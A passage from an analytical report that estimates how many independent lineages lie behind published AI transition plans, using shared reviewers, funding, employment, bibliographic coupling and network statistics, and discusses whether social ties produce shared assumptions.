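where the sum covers every paper k that they wrote together and nₖ is its number of authors. In Newman's example, two scientists wrote three papers together, which had four, two and three authors. Their link has a strength of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6.

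With this choice, each paper gives an author a total of 1, divided among the co-authors, so the author's links add up to the number of papers they co-wrote.

The Columbia study, *What holds AI safety together?*, weighted each pair of co-authors by 1/√(n − 1) and called this Newman's weighting, although Newman's formula has no square root. The difference matters for long author lists such as that of Google DeepMind's plan, which has about 30 authors. Newman's rule would give each pair 0.03, while the square-root version would give them 0.19. Each author's total from that plan would be 1 under Newman's rule and 5.4 under the square-root version. The square-root version still reduces the weight of links on big papers, but it makes their authors look much better connected than people who write in pairs.

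The same rule works for plans if the roles are swapped, so that a reader who helped n plans adds 1/(n − 1) to the link between any two of them. Karnofsky helped three, so he adds 1/2 to each of three links. Shulman and Toner each helped two, so each adds 1 to one link. *AI 2027* then has links of 1.5 to both *Situational Awareness* and OpenAI's plan, and the link between those two is 0.5. As a check, the links from *AI 2027* add up to 3, the number of its readers who also helped another plan.

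It is debatable whether Karnofsky should count for less because he helped with more plans. Newman assumed that people divide their time, and someone who reads many drafts may well spend less time on each. But someone with a strong view can repeat it to three authors as easily as to one. The calculations below therefore use plain counts, except where Newman's weights are specified.

### Components and communities

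The simplest way to count lineages is to count components, which are groups of linked plans. Shared readers link *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* and OpenAI's plan, directly or indirectly, but *Keep the Future Human* has no such link to any of them. This method therefore gives two lineages.

However, a few names can change the result. There would be four components if Karnofsky, Shulman and Toner had declined to be thanked, and only one if the same person had helped both Aguirre and one of the other authors.

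Community detection tries to do better by looking for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The most common method chooses the grouping with the highest modularity, which compares the links inside each group with the number expected if links fell at random:

Q = Σ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²].

The sum covers every group s. L is the number of links in the whole network, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the number of link ends attached to its members. If the links are weighted, sums of weights replace these counts.

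In the four-plan example, maximizing modularity gives the same two groups as counting connected components. Q is 0 if the three connected plans stay together and negative if they are split in any way.

In larger networks, modularity can miss obvious groups. *Resolution limit in community detection*, by Fortunato and Barthélemy, gives the example of 30 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. Every node is linked to the other four in its group, and one link joins each group to the next. Keeping the 30 groups separate gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbours into 15 larger groups gives 0.888, so the method prefers the wrong answer. The paper shows that the method can merge two groups when each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the whole network, even if only one link joins them. Adding links elsewhere in the network can therefore cause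 two groups to be merged.

This could easily happen with all thirteen plans. Suppose that the links between them have a total weight of 50. Two plans from one organisation share three people, two from another also share three, and only one person connects the two pairs. Each pair also has one link to the rest of the network. Keeping the pairs apart contributes 0.107 to modularity and merging them contributes 0.114, so the method would count them as one lineage, although a reader would see two organisations linked by one person.

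Some versions of modularity let the analyst adjust the size of the groups to look for. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that this doesn't solve the problem when groups differ greatly in size. Low settings merge small groups, high settings split large ones, and no setting avoided both errors in their test networks. Modularity is also very sensitive to individual links, according to the review *Community detection in graphs* (2009), which is a serious weakness when a link may depend on whether someone agreed to be thanked. Community detection can suggest groups to investigate by hand, but it shouldn't be used to count lineages.

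### An effective number of lineages

Ecologists have a similar counting problem. Their usual measures of diversity treat any two species as completely different, so six kinds of barnacle count as much as six wildly different animals. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, proposed a family of measures that take similarity into account. The version used here is

D = 1 / Σ pᵢ pⱼ Zᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers every pair of plans i and j, including each plan paired with itself. The weight of plan i is pᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Zᵢⱼ is the similarity of plans i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, and every plan has a similarity of 1 to itself.

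The sum is the average similarity of two plans picked at random, when the same plan can be picked twice. If four equally weighted plans have nothing in common, both picks are the same plan a quarter of the time, so the average is 1/4 and D is 4. If all four are identical, the average is 1 and D is 1.

To apply the formula, the analyst needs to convert shared names into similarities, for example by dividing the number of shared names by the length of the shorter list. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* then have a similarity of 2/9 (0.222), *AI 2027* and OpenAI's plan have 2/10 (0.200), and *Situational Awareness* and OpenAI's plan have 1/9 (0.111). The other three pairs have a similarity of 0.

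The three similarities add up to 0.533. The full sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, and the four plans paired with themselves add 4. With equal weights of 1/4, the average similarity is (4 + 2 × 0.533)/16, or 0.317, so D is 1/0.317, or about 3.2.

There is a shortcut when all n plans have equal weight. Let r be the mean similarity between different plans. There are n pairs of a plan with itself and n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different plans, so the sum is [n + n(n − 1)r]/n², which simplifies to [1 + (n − 1)r]/n. Therefore

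D = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

In the example, the mean similarity r is 0.533 divided by the six pairs, or 0.089, and 4/(1 + 3 × 0.089) again gives 3.2. Statisticians use the same formula for the effective size of a sample whose observations are correlated. D can never exceed 1/r, however many plans there are, so at this value of r even a thousand plans would count as no more than about 11 independent lineages.

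We can test the shortcut on the two mill informants in the report's first example. Their shared accounting convention gives their errors a correlation of 0.44, so the shortcut gives 2/(1 + 0.44) = 1.4 independent informants. The exact calculation from the odds gave 1.3, which means the shortcut comes close when r measures how often sources are wrong together. Shared names are only a proxy for that, and this example doesn't show whether they are a good one.

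### Choosing how to measure similarity

Dividing by the shorter list is only one option, and the choice affects the answer more than anything else in the basic calculation.

| Similarity measure | *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* and OpenAI | *Situational Awareness* and OpenAI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared names divided by the shorter list | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 3.2 |
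| Average of the shares for the two lists | 0.124 | 0.113 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| Shared names divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 3.6 |
| Shared names divided by all the names on either list | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.056 | 3.8 |

The last measure makes two plans look more independent when one of them thanks many people. Even if the *AI 2027* list had included all nine of Aschenbrenner's names, the similarity would have been only 9/79, or 0.11. The shorter-list measure can overstate the overlap, because a long enough list will eventually include everyone on the shorter one. The two figures are reasonable lower and upper estimates for these lists, and there is no strong reason to pick a point between them.

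Newman's weights give a figure inside that range. With links of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 divided by the shorter list, D is 3.4.

Leinster and Cobbold expected critics to object that the choice of similarities is subjective. They answered that diversity itself depends on which characteristics matter, and that refusing to choose amounts to assuming that nothing is similar to anything else. Their butterfly example shows that the choice can reverse a conclusion. When they treated every species in a survey of an Ecuadorian rainforest as completely different, butterflies of one subfamily were more diverse in the canopy than in the understorey. Most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus, so the understorey became more diverse by most of their measures once they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, a figure they admitted was arbitrary.

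Ignoring similarity can only raise the effective number. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the measure to places shown in AI-generated images, wrongly describes the similarity-sensitive number as always the larger one. An analyst who followed that remark would think that ignoring ties was cautious, when it gives the highest possible count.

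The formula for D is one member of a family. The general version has a setting, q, which controls how much attention goes to unusual plans:

D = [Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1)]^(1/(1 − q)).

Here (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between plan i and a plan picked at random, which Leinster and Cobbold call its ordinariness. The simpler formula is the case q = 2. At q = 0, unusual plans have the most influence, and as q grows the result depends more and more on the most ordinary plan. For the four lists, with similarities based on the shorter list, q makes little difference, since D falls only from 3.2 at q = 0 to 2.8 as q goes to infinity. The general formula is undefined at q = 1, where its limit gives 3.2.

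The weights matter more. Someone might give *AI 2027* half the total weight because it has had more influence than the others, leaving a sixth for each of the other plans. D would then fall to 2.4. With the same weights but no shared readers, D would be 3.0, so the unequal weights account for most of the fall from four.

The mathematics book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains that any set of similarities has a maximum that no choice of weights can exceed, whatever the value of q. For the shorter-list similarities, the maximum is 3.22. Equal weights already give 3.16, so adjusting the weights could make the plans look only slightly more independent.

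### Shared references as a check

Bibliographic coupling links two texts that cite the same source. The information scientist Kessler introduced it in 1963, according to *On Fractional Approach to Analysis of Linked Networks* (2019). The calculation is the same as for shared readers, except that the grid's columns are references instead of people.

Bibliographic coupling is therefore a useful check on the personnel data. It needs no biographies or acknowledgments, so reviewers who prefer anonymity don't affect it. It also works for new documents, because its links come from what the authors chose to cite at the time of writing. *Complex Systems Science* (2012) preferred it to co-citation, which links two texts when later works cite them together, because recent papers have not had time to collect citations.

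Long reference lists cause the same problem as long thank-you lists. Survey articles, which cite almost everything, would seem close to every other paper. *On bibliographic networks* (2013) corrects for this by taking the share of each text's references that also appear in the other and averaging the two shares. This is the same measure that gave 3.4 for the thank-you lists.

Small overlaps are hard to interpret, however. *Generating Local Maps of Science using Deep Bibliographic Coupling* (2021) warns that two or three shared references out of 20 mean little, and that two papers chosen at random will almost never share any. *Superintelligence Strategy* has 52 references. If a rival plan also had 52 references and shared three of them, the similarity would be 6%, which could happen just because both cite the same well-known books.

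Pooling all the references from one organisation would assume that everything it publishes has the same origins, which is part of what the count of lineages is meant to test. It would give more data, though, and researchers do pool references this way for journals and universities.

Comparing references is most useful when the result differs from the personnel data. If two plans share many references but no readers, they probably draw on the same evidence and so are less independent than they appear from their acknowledgements. Plans with several shared readers may still draw on different evidence if they have hardly any references in common.

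### How much overlap to expect by chance

People who write about superintelligence draw their reviewers from a small community, so two authors who chose reviewers at random would share some even if they had no special connection.

Suppose the community has N people, and *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner picked 79 and nine of them at random. Each of Aschenbrenner's nine has a 79/N chance of being on the other list, so the expected overlap is 9 × 79/N, or 711/N. In a community of 300, that is 2.4 people, more than the two the lists actually share. In a community of 1,000, it is 0.7.

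| Pair | Shared names | Expected if N = 300 | Chance of at least as many | Expected if N = 1,000 | Chance of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* | 2 | 2.4 | 73% | 0.7 | 15% |
| *AI 2027* and OpenAI (2023) | 2 | 2.6 | 79% | 0.8 | 18% |
| *Situational Awareness* and OpenAI (2023) | 1 | 0.3 | 27% | 0.09 | 9% |

If the community has 300 people, two names shared with *AI 2027* are no sign of a special relationship. If it has 1,000, they are weak evidence of one, since two or more shared names would still occur by chance about one time in six. The single name shared by the two short lists is slightly stronger evidence than either pair of names shared with the long list.

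*Keep the Future Human* and *AI 2027* have no readers in common, which is more surprising if the community is small. In a community of 300 people, Aguirre's ten readers and the 79 from *AI 2027* should have about 2.6 people in common by chance, and the probability of no overlap is only 4%. In a community of 1,000, that probability is 44%. So if the community is small, shared readers are weaker evidence of a link between plans, while Aguirre's separate set of readers is stronger evidence that he drew on a different group. The list fits this, since he mostly asked people at his own organisation.

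Nobody knows N, the number of people the names could have been drawn from. It must be at least 104, because the four lists name that many people. The Columbia network has 1,815 authors, but many of them are unlikely candidates to read a policy essay, and several of the executives and bloggers on the lists may not have written any AI safety papers. If the names were chosen at random, the expected number of shared names across all six pairs of lists would be 2,571/N. The actual number is five, which is about what random choice from 500 people would produce.

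Authors do not choose readers at random. If they did, the chance that at least one person would appear on three of the four lists, as Karnofsky does, would be about 23% in a community of 300 and about 2% in a community of 1,000. Most authors want comments from a few well-known people, and this alone can produce overlaps. If a community of 1,000 had 100 prominent members and every author picked half of their readers from that group, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* would share 2.0 names on average. They actually share two.

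These tests show whether two authors were unusually likely to consult the same people, but not whether those people affected both plans. If Aschenbrenner and Altman both talked to Karnofsky only because everyone does, he still had the chance to pass the same assumption to both of them. Subtracting the expected overlap before calculating the effective number would therefore be a mistake.

### Adding funding and employment

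Funding can join the two components. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names Jaan Tallinn as the source of its grants to the AI Futures Project. These grants were $505,000 in the 2024 round, $1,535,000 plus $500,000 in matching funds in 2025, and $1,305,000 in 2026. Tallinn also commented on *Keep the Future Human* and sits on the board of Aguirre's employer, the Future of Life Institute, as its *Our people* page confirms. So Tallinn links the fourth plan to *AI 2027*, and the number of components falls from two to one.

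This link is much weaker than that result suggests. Only the 2024 grant is likely to have come early enough to affect *AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025. Tallinn also didn't necessarily choose the project himself. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a changing group of independent assessors recommends the grants, guided by the funders' priorities but free to support other work. The link also appears only if the analyst merges two layers, since Tallinn funded one plan and read a draft of the other.

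Newman's argument about divided attention applies well to funders. Tallinn paid for more than 70 grants in the 2024 round. If the link between each pair of recipients were weighted 1/(n − 1), each link would be below 0.015. The component count would still fall to one, because any link, however weak, puts two recipients in the same component.

The effective number changes less. Even if Tallinn counts as much as a draft reader, adding him to the *AI 2027* list gives that plan and *Keep the Future Human* a similarity of 1/10. D then falls from 3.2 to 3.0.

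Employment makes a larger difference. Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Altman all worked at OpenAI at the same time, so by that standard their three plans are linked to one another and Aguirre's is linked to none. If, as a deliberately crude test, each pair among those three plans has a similarity of 1 and every other pair has 0, D is 1.6.

That figure is below two, even though the method treats three plans as identical and one as different, because the merged lineage has three-quarters of the weight. At q = 0, the general formula gives exactly 2. The choice of q hardly mattered for the thank-you lists, but it matters when one lineage is much larger than the rest.

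The analyst can combine layers by taking a weighted average of their similarities. If shared readers and shared employers each count for half, D is 2.1. But none of the three authors worked on the same team, so the employment layer is empty by the strictest standard. Averaging in an empty layer gives 3.5, which is higher than the 3.2 from readers alone. That increase makes sense only if the lack of a shared team is evidence that the plans are different. If the analyst couldn't find out who worked together, it is better to leave the layer out.

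### What the missing names could change

Three of the four lists leave people out. For example, the list for *AI 2027* names only some of the "hundreds" of people who reviewed it for the AI Futures Project. Only the list for *Keep The Future Human* shows no sign of omitting anyone.

Missing names can join components but can never separate them, so the component count from incomplete lists is always a maximum. The effect on the effective number depends on which names are missing and how the analyst measures similarity. Three changes show the possibilities:

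- If "the OpenAI team" that Altman thanks included Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, whom Aschenbrenner also thanks, Altman's list would have 12 names and would share three with Aschenbrenner's.
- If the full *AI 2027* list were three times as long, with shared names in the same proportion, it would have 237 names, including six from each of the lists it overlaps with now.
- If Tallinn counts as a contact of *AI 2027*, that plan shares one name with *Keep the Future Human*.

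| Lists used | Components | Effective number, shorter list | Effective number, all names |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| With Leike and Sutskever at OpenAI | 2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| With three times as many *AI 2027* reviewers | 2 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| With Tallinn | 1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| With all three changes | 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Lengthening the *AI 2027* list affects the two similarity measures very differently. Dividing the number of shared names by the length of the shorter list makes D fall a long way, because six of Aschenbrenner's nine names would now be shared. Dividing by the total number of names hardly changes D, because the new reviewers enlarge the total as fast as they add to the overlap. The second measure is more stable only because it gives little weight to contacts that may be important.

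The assumption of equal proportions could be wrong in either direction. Reviewers at AI companies had more reason to stay anonymous, and several people on Aschenbrenner's and Altman's lists worked at such companies, so the true overlap may be larger. But authors have good reason to name well-known people, and the people on more than one list tend to be well known, so most of the shared names may already be public.

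If the *AI 2027* list had 237 reviewers instead of 79, the overlap with Aschenbrenner's nine names expected by chance would triple to 2,133/N, or about two people in a community of 1,000. Six shared names would be far above that, and much stronger evidence of a connection than the two in the published lists.

For draft reading alone, the effective number for these four plans is between 2.2 and 3.8. Treating a shared employer as a complete match lowers it to 1.6. Better records could narrow the part of the range that comes from missing names. For example, if AI Futures Project published the number of reviewers at each company, without naming them, an analyst could estimate the hidden overlap much better. But the gap between 3.2 and 3.8 in the published lists would remain, because it depends on how the analyst defines similarity.

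## Whether shared ties produce shared assumptions

The effective number of lineages is calculated from shared names, but shared names matter to a reader only if they lead to shared mistakes. The argument from connected authors to shared mistakes has four premises:

1. The authors of two plans had contact, directly or through someone else.
2. The contact changed what at least one of them believed.
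3. Both plans depend on that belief.
4. If the belief is wrong, both plans fail because of it.

Job histories and acknowledgments are good evidence of contact, but they seldom show that anyone changed their mind. A plan's premises are easier to check, because anyone can read the text, but a plan may include a premise to suit its audience. According to Mowshowitz, Thomas Larsen defended the emphasis on a race with China in *AI 2040* by saying that people in Washington already talk this way. Two plans could share that framing just because their authors hope to persuade the same officials.

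A wrong belief shared by two plans can also have very different consequences for each. Mowshowitz takes *AI 2040* seriously but thinks carrying it out would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Carrying out Google DeepMind's plan would be a much smaller mistake in that case, because better training and monitoring are useful for weaker AI too.

### Four explanations for agreement

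Connected authors may agree because one influenced the other, because they already agreed when they met (homophily), because they saw the same evidence, or because someone selected them for their views.

Researchers can influence each other through publications as well as conversations. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, many choices in the *AI 2027* model came from an earlier model by Tom Davidson, the former Open Philanthropy researcher. Some of Davidson's inputs were badly wrong, and correcting them would move his median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. The *AI 2027* model's errors instead made its predicted dates too early, so the team did not simply copy Davidson's mistake when it borrowed his approach.

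Homophily, the tendency of like-minded people to group together, plausibly explains some of the agreement among former OpenAI staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, published his first AI scenario in 2021, the year before OpenAI hired him. Two people who reached the same view separately count as two independent sources, even if they later work together. But a shared trait, such as a taste for dramatic forecasts, may have led both to that view, and they could then both be wrong for the same reason even if they had never met.

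Shared evidence has moved some forecasts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that his median date for broadly superhuman AI was in the mid-2030s a year before *AI 2027* came out. It moved to about 2031 after he worked on a forecast that extended METR's trend. Forecasts that use this trend share its flaws. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) points out that METR's human testers were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand. Experts doing familiar work would have been faster, which would make the AI's achievements look smaller.

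Selection can produce agreement among people who have never influenced each other. Funders and employers choose whom to support, and authors choose whether to write a plan. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea of planning the transition at all and prefers to muddle through, according to Mowshowitz. Someone with that view is unlikely to write a transition plan, so a sample of plans will include few by people who share it.

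If two plans share assumptions because of influence or common evidence, that is a reason to count them as less than two independent sources. Selecting people who already held those assumptions is not by itself a reason to do so, but it leaves readers with a one-sided sample of views.

### Why ties alone cannot reveal influence

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, asked why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey might have inspired him. They might have become friends through a thrill-seeking club, or because both liked jumping off bridges. Or the bridge might have been collapsing, making it safer for both to jump. Holding Joey back would stop Ian only if Joey's jump was part of the cause. Likewise, *AI 2027* would be different without Larsen's time at MIRI only if he brought something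 from there to the scenario.

Their proof assumes that people have a hidden trait that affects both whom they befriend and how they behave. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his trait. Because similar people tend to become friends, Joey's trait is a clue to Ian's, and Ian's trait helps to predict what Ian will do next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. Without further assumptions, researchers cannot tell how much of the prediction comes from influence, however much data they have on friendships and behaviour, and even if they account for Ian's own past behaviour.

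One proposed solution was to look at friendships that only one person acknowledges. In a study of obesity, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler argued that influence should run mainly from the person named as a friend to the person who named them. If the named friend's weight predicted the other person's weight better than the reverse, that would suggest influence. Acknowledgments also run one way, so someone could try the same test on draft readers. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found a difference between the two directions. This can happen when the people named differ systematically from those who name them and the hidden trait affects behaviour differently at different levels. Draft readers probably differ from authors in this way, since many authors ask someone more senior or better known.

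Influence can also look like the effect of a trait. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave each person one of two traits and a random choice between two colours. People with the same trait tended to be linked, and occasionally someone copied a neighbour's choice. After 3,000 updates, one colour had become associated with one trait, although the trait had no effect on anyone's preference. In one run the association reversed. So if most people at safety nonprofits think alignment is very hard, that opinion could have spread through a group of cautious people by chance, rather than because cautious people are drawn to it.

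Researchers could separate the explanations if they knew enough about the hidden trait, but with social data they seldom do. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and who both gain weight because of their injuries. A researcher who did not know about the injuries would think one student's weight gain had affected the other's. To avoid such mistakes, researchers need extremely detailed and expensive data on everything that might bring people together.

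The plan authors are easier to study than the students in one respect, because many of them published their opinions for years before they met. Records of particular exchanges, such as Nate Soares's comments on OpenAI's draft, also give information that a network lacks. The proof limits what anyone can learn from a list of ties and opinions, but influence may still be detectable in a well-documented case.

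### Overlapping research groups in biomedicine

Researchers in biomedicine have checked whether agreement between connected authors is less reliable. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans collected 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases a gene's activity. They compared these claims with results from a separate programme in which robots had tested thousands of drugs on many kinds of cell, and counted a claim as replicated if the robots' results pointed in the same direction.

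When two papers reported on the same claim, they agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they did not. Papers without a shared author therefore disagreed about ten times as often.

Danchev and colleagues tested whether independence made claims more reliable by comparing the most and least independent of 2,493 claims in several ways. Each claim had support from several papers and a consistent effect in the robotic experiments.

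| Difference between claims | Odds of replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Most rather than least independent authors | 6.3 times as high | 4.1 to 9.8 |
| Most rather than least independent methods | 6.3 times as high | 3.4 to 11.5 |
| Most rather than least independent references | 5.5 times as high | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Most rather than least centralised research community | 0.36 times as high | 0.27 to 0.48 |

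A community is centralised if a few researchers write most of the papers on a claim. When all the support for a claim came from a centralised community, the claim was only about as likely to replicate as one from a single paper, even if the support was wide. Counting that support as a single paper is much the same as treating connected transition plans as one source.

When Danchev and colleagues included all the measures in one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of the others. Dominance by a few people may therefore matter more than scattered overlaps. The study is also observational, so Shalizi and Thomas's objection applies. Researchers who keep working together may study different kinds of claims from those who do not.

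The result may not apply to transition plans, mainly because nobody can run a plan thousands of times and compare its results with an outside standard. The world will either reach a treaty in time or not, and an author who was right for the wrong reasons will look the same as one who was right for good reasons. Even if repetition were possible, it would not settle everything. In a mathematical model of research, *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* found that scientists can confirm a result many times without getting closer to the truth.

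The ties also differ, because Danchev and colleagues studied people who had reported on the same claim more than once, while no listed author has signed transition plans from two organisations. The study's measure of independence runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the proportion of all names that appear on both lists. Even the acknowledgments for *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, OpenAI's 2023 plan and *Keep the Future Human* score 0.98. The biomedical result is therefore most relevant to pairs such as *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, which share four listed authors.

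### Reasons to think that ties do little harm

Draft readers can remove errors as well as spread them. Outsiders can see the mistakes that remain in a published paper but not the ones a draft reader caught, so the public record makes draft readers look less useful than they are.

Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027*, though some saw only parts of it, and they missed errors in its timelines model. Two outsiders, Peter Johnson and a computational physicist known as titotal, found the errors afterwards. The model forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. After corrections prompted by the two critics and a few smaller ones by the team, one version's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

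That looks bad for the original reviewers, but it doesn't show that their ties to the project made them less critical, because most of them may never have opened the code. AI Futures Project also paid each critic $500 from the bounties it had offered. Lifland even checked titotal's critique of his work for factual errors before it was published.

The criticism corrected the team's calculations more than its assumptions. Some runs of the model assumed that the length of task an AI could do would double in 4.5 months, and that each further doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Under that rule, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months (4.5/0.1), so the AI can handle tasks of any length within that time, whatever length it starts from. When a Reddit user changed the starting length in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman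 coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The outsiders fixed a bug and weakened some of Lifland's arguments, but he still thinks some form of faster-than-exponential growth is likely. He originally gave it a weight of 45% and now gives it 90%. He argues that an AI better than people at everything would, by definition, have no limit on the length of task it could do.

Reviewers may also see a draft too late to change a premise. *AI 2027* took its main date from Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Even after his median moved later, the team kept that date because, according to Lifland, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

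People with close ties still disagree on important questions. Lifland put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, while many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, one of those co-authors, expected an aligned AI to follow the company's written specification, while Lifland thought it more likely to adopt the goals its developers intended.

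The *AI 2040* team also includes people who have worked with MIRI or OpenAI, but these ties have not produced agreement on whether to halt. Soares still prefers a shutdown to relying on AI for help with alignment. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, but that a very large number of fast, aligned AI researchers might finish in a few years. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world carries out his plan. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so it could become something close to the halt Soares wants.

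Richard Ngo is another example. He had worked with Kokotajlo at OpenAI and helped critique drafts of *AI 2040*, yet he publicly rejected its picture of a race with China. He also wanted a slower handover to AI and doubted that AI would spread through the economy as quickly as the scenario predicts. Such disagreement is more informative than praise from a colleague, because contact and friendship usually push people towards agreement.

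### Two assumptions compared

Many of the plans assume that AI will soon speed up AI research, and many treat the United States and China as the decisive actors. If shared ties produce these assumptions, the best-connected plans should share them and the others should often lack them.

| Plan | AI speeds up AI research | The US and China are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yes, without a firm date | Partly, since a ban needs many countries |
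| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Yes, they lead the coalition |
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes, and governments should prevent it | Partly, within wider institutions |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Yes | Partly, within law and treaties |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes |
| *AI 2040* | Yes | Yes, at first |
| *Situational Awareness* | Yes | Yes |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Yes | Yes, as the main rivals |
| OpenAI (2023) | Possibly | No |
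| OpenAI (2026) | The plan does not depend on it | No, companies act first |
| Amodei | Yes, it has begun | Partly, after agreement among democracies |
| Google DeepMind | Possibly | No |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Not enough to produce superintelligence soon | No |

Eleven of the thirteen plans treat faster AI research as at least a serious possibility. Two of the less connected plans offer the best tests of whether shared ties explain this agreement. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, which had a separate set of reviewers, accepts the assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and share no employer with the other plans' authors, do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence soon.

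People responding to *AI 2040* were also divided. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued that diminishing returns make it unlikely that AI could improve very rapidly through better software alone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said he did not know whether AI would remain a normal technology or become superintelligent by around 2030. He suggested that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%.

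This pattern is consistent with influence, since most of the doubters are outside the group of connected authors, but it is equally consistent with selection. Someone who doesn't expect AI to speed up its own development has less reason to join the AI Futures Project or write a plan for surviving superintelligence. Evidence has also become a better explanation for agreement over time. Amodei could report in 2026 that AI was already speeding up research at his company, whereas Altman could only raise the possibility in 2023. Agreement among the older plans therefore needs more explanation than agreement among the newer ones.

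The assumption about the US and China is different, because shared ties explain it poorly. RAND, the White House and Eric Schmidt's commission on AI all treated competition with China as central, although most of their members had never shared an employer with AI safety researchers. The commission did so in 2021, before any of the thirteen plans appeared. The company plans have many ties to *AI 2027* but give the two countries a smaller role, probably because they mainly cover what companies should do. The simplest explanation for the assumption is that authors can see for themselves that most of the leading AI companies are in the US and China.

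Even the AI Futures Project treats an agreement between the US and China as a starting point. Astral Codex Ten calls that agreement the "linchpin" of *AI 2040*, but it would later include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. By July 2026 Kokotajlo thought the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argued that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances.

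Authors with no ties to each other could still be wrong about China in the same way, because no Chinese organisation wrote any of the thirteen plans. Some critics of *AI 2040* argued that China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that kept the US ahead. If they are right, several plans would fail for the same reason, and tracing shared readers and employers would not have revealed it.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

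One test is to compare what people wrote before and after they changed jobs. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario came before his time at OpenAI and *AI 2027* came after it, so an analyst could check which assumptions in the second were new. But general opinion about AI also changed during those years, especially after ChatGPT, and people may change jobs because their views are already changing. The analyst would need a comparison group of people who had similar views in 2021 but did not join OpenAI.

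Former OpenAI employees who worked there at different times, as Amodei and Kokotajlo did, could help show why former colleagues share assumptions. If they agree as closely as those who overlapped, OpenAI's choice of staff is a better explanation than conversations at work. Too few people wrote the plans for this test, but a large employer may have enough former staff who have published forecasts.

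Fellowships offer an even better comparison. MATS turns away most of its applicants, and those just above and just below the cutoff are probably very similar. If MATS asked both groups for their views before the programme and again a year later, any gap that opened between them would most likely be due to the programme and what followed from it. A gap between fellows and the general public could instead be due to how MATS chose the fellows.

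Drafts could show when an assumption entered a plan. Lifland wrote the first version of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined them around the middle of that year. If the early draft already has misaligned AI taking over, Larsen cannot have brought that idea from MIRI. Lifland says the team already expected misalignment when it began, but the draft would be better evidence than his memory, since he may also have been thinking of the period after Larsen joined.

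Comparing drafts would also show which errors the readers removed. The authors would need to keep each reader's comments with the version that reader saw. They could then count their changes to criticised and uncriticised passages. Soares's notes make such a count possible for Altman's draft.

The most direct test for shared errors is to score forecasts and check whether connected people get the same questions wrong. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be wrong on about four questions. If they are both wrong on 12, the correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5, and together they are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters.

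Some of that correlation would come from surprising events that nearly everyone failed to predict, so the analyst should also calculate the correlation for forecasters with no documented ties. If it is also 0.5, the ties add nothing to the correlation. A few dozen questions would not be enough for this test, because 20 questions would produce fewer than one shared mistake on average.

The forecasts must also be independent. When Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates for AGI later after *AI 2027* came out, each chose his own inputs, but both used a new model that their team had built. A structural mistake in that model could make both forecasts wrong even if the two men never discussed them.
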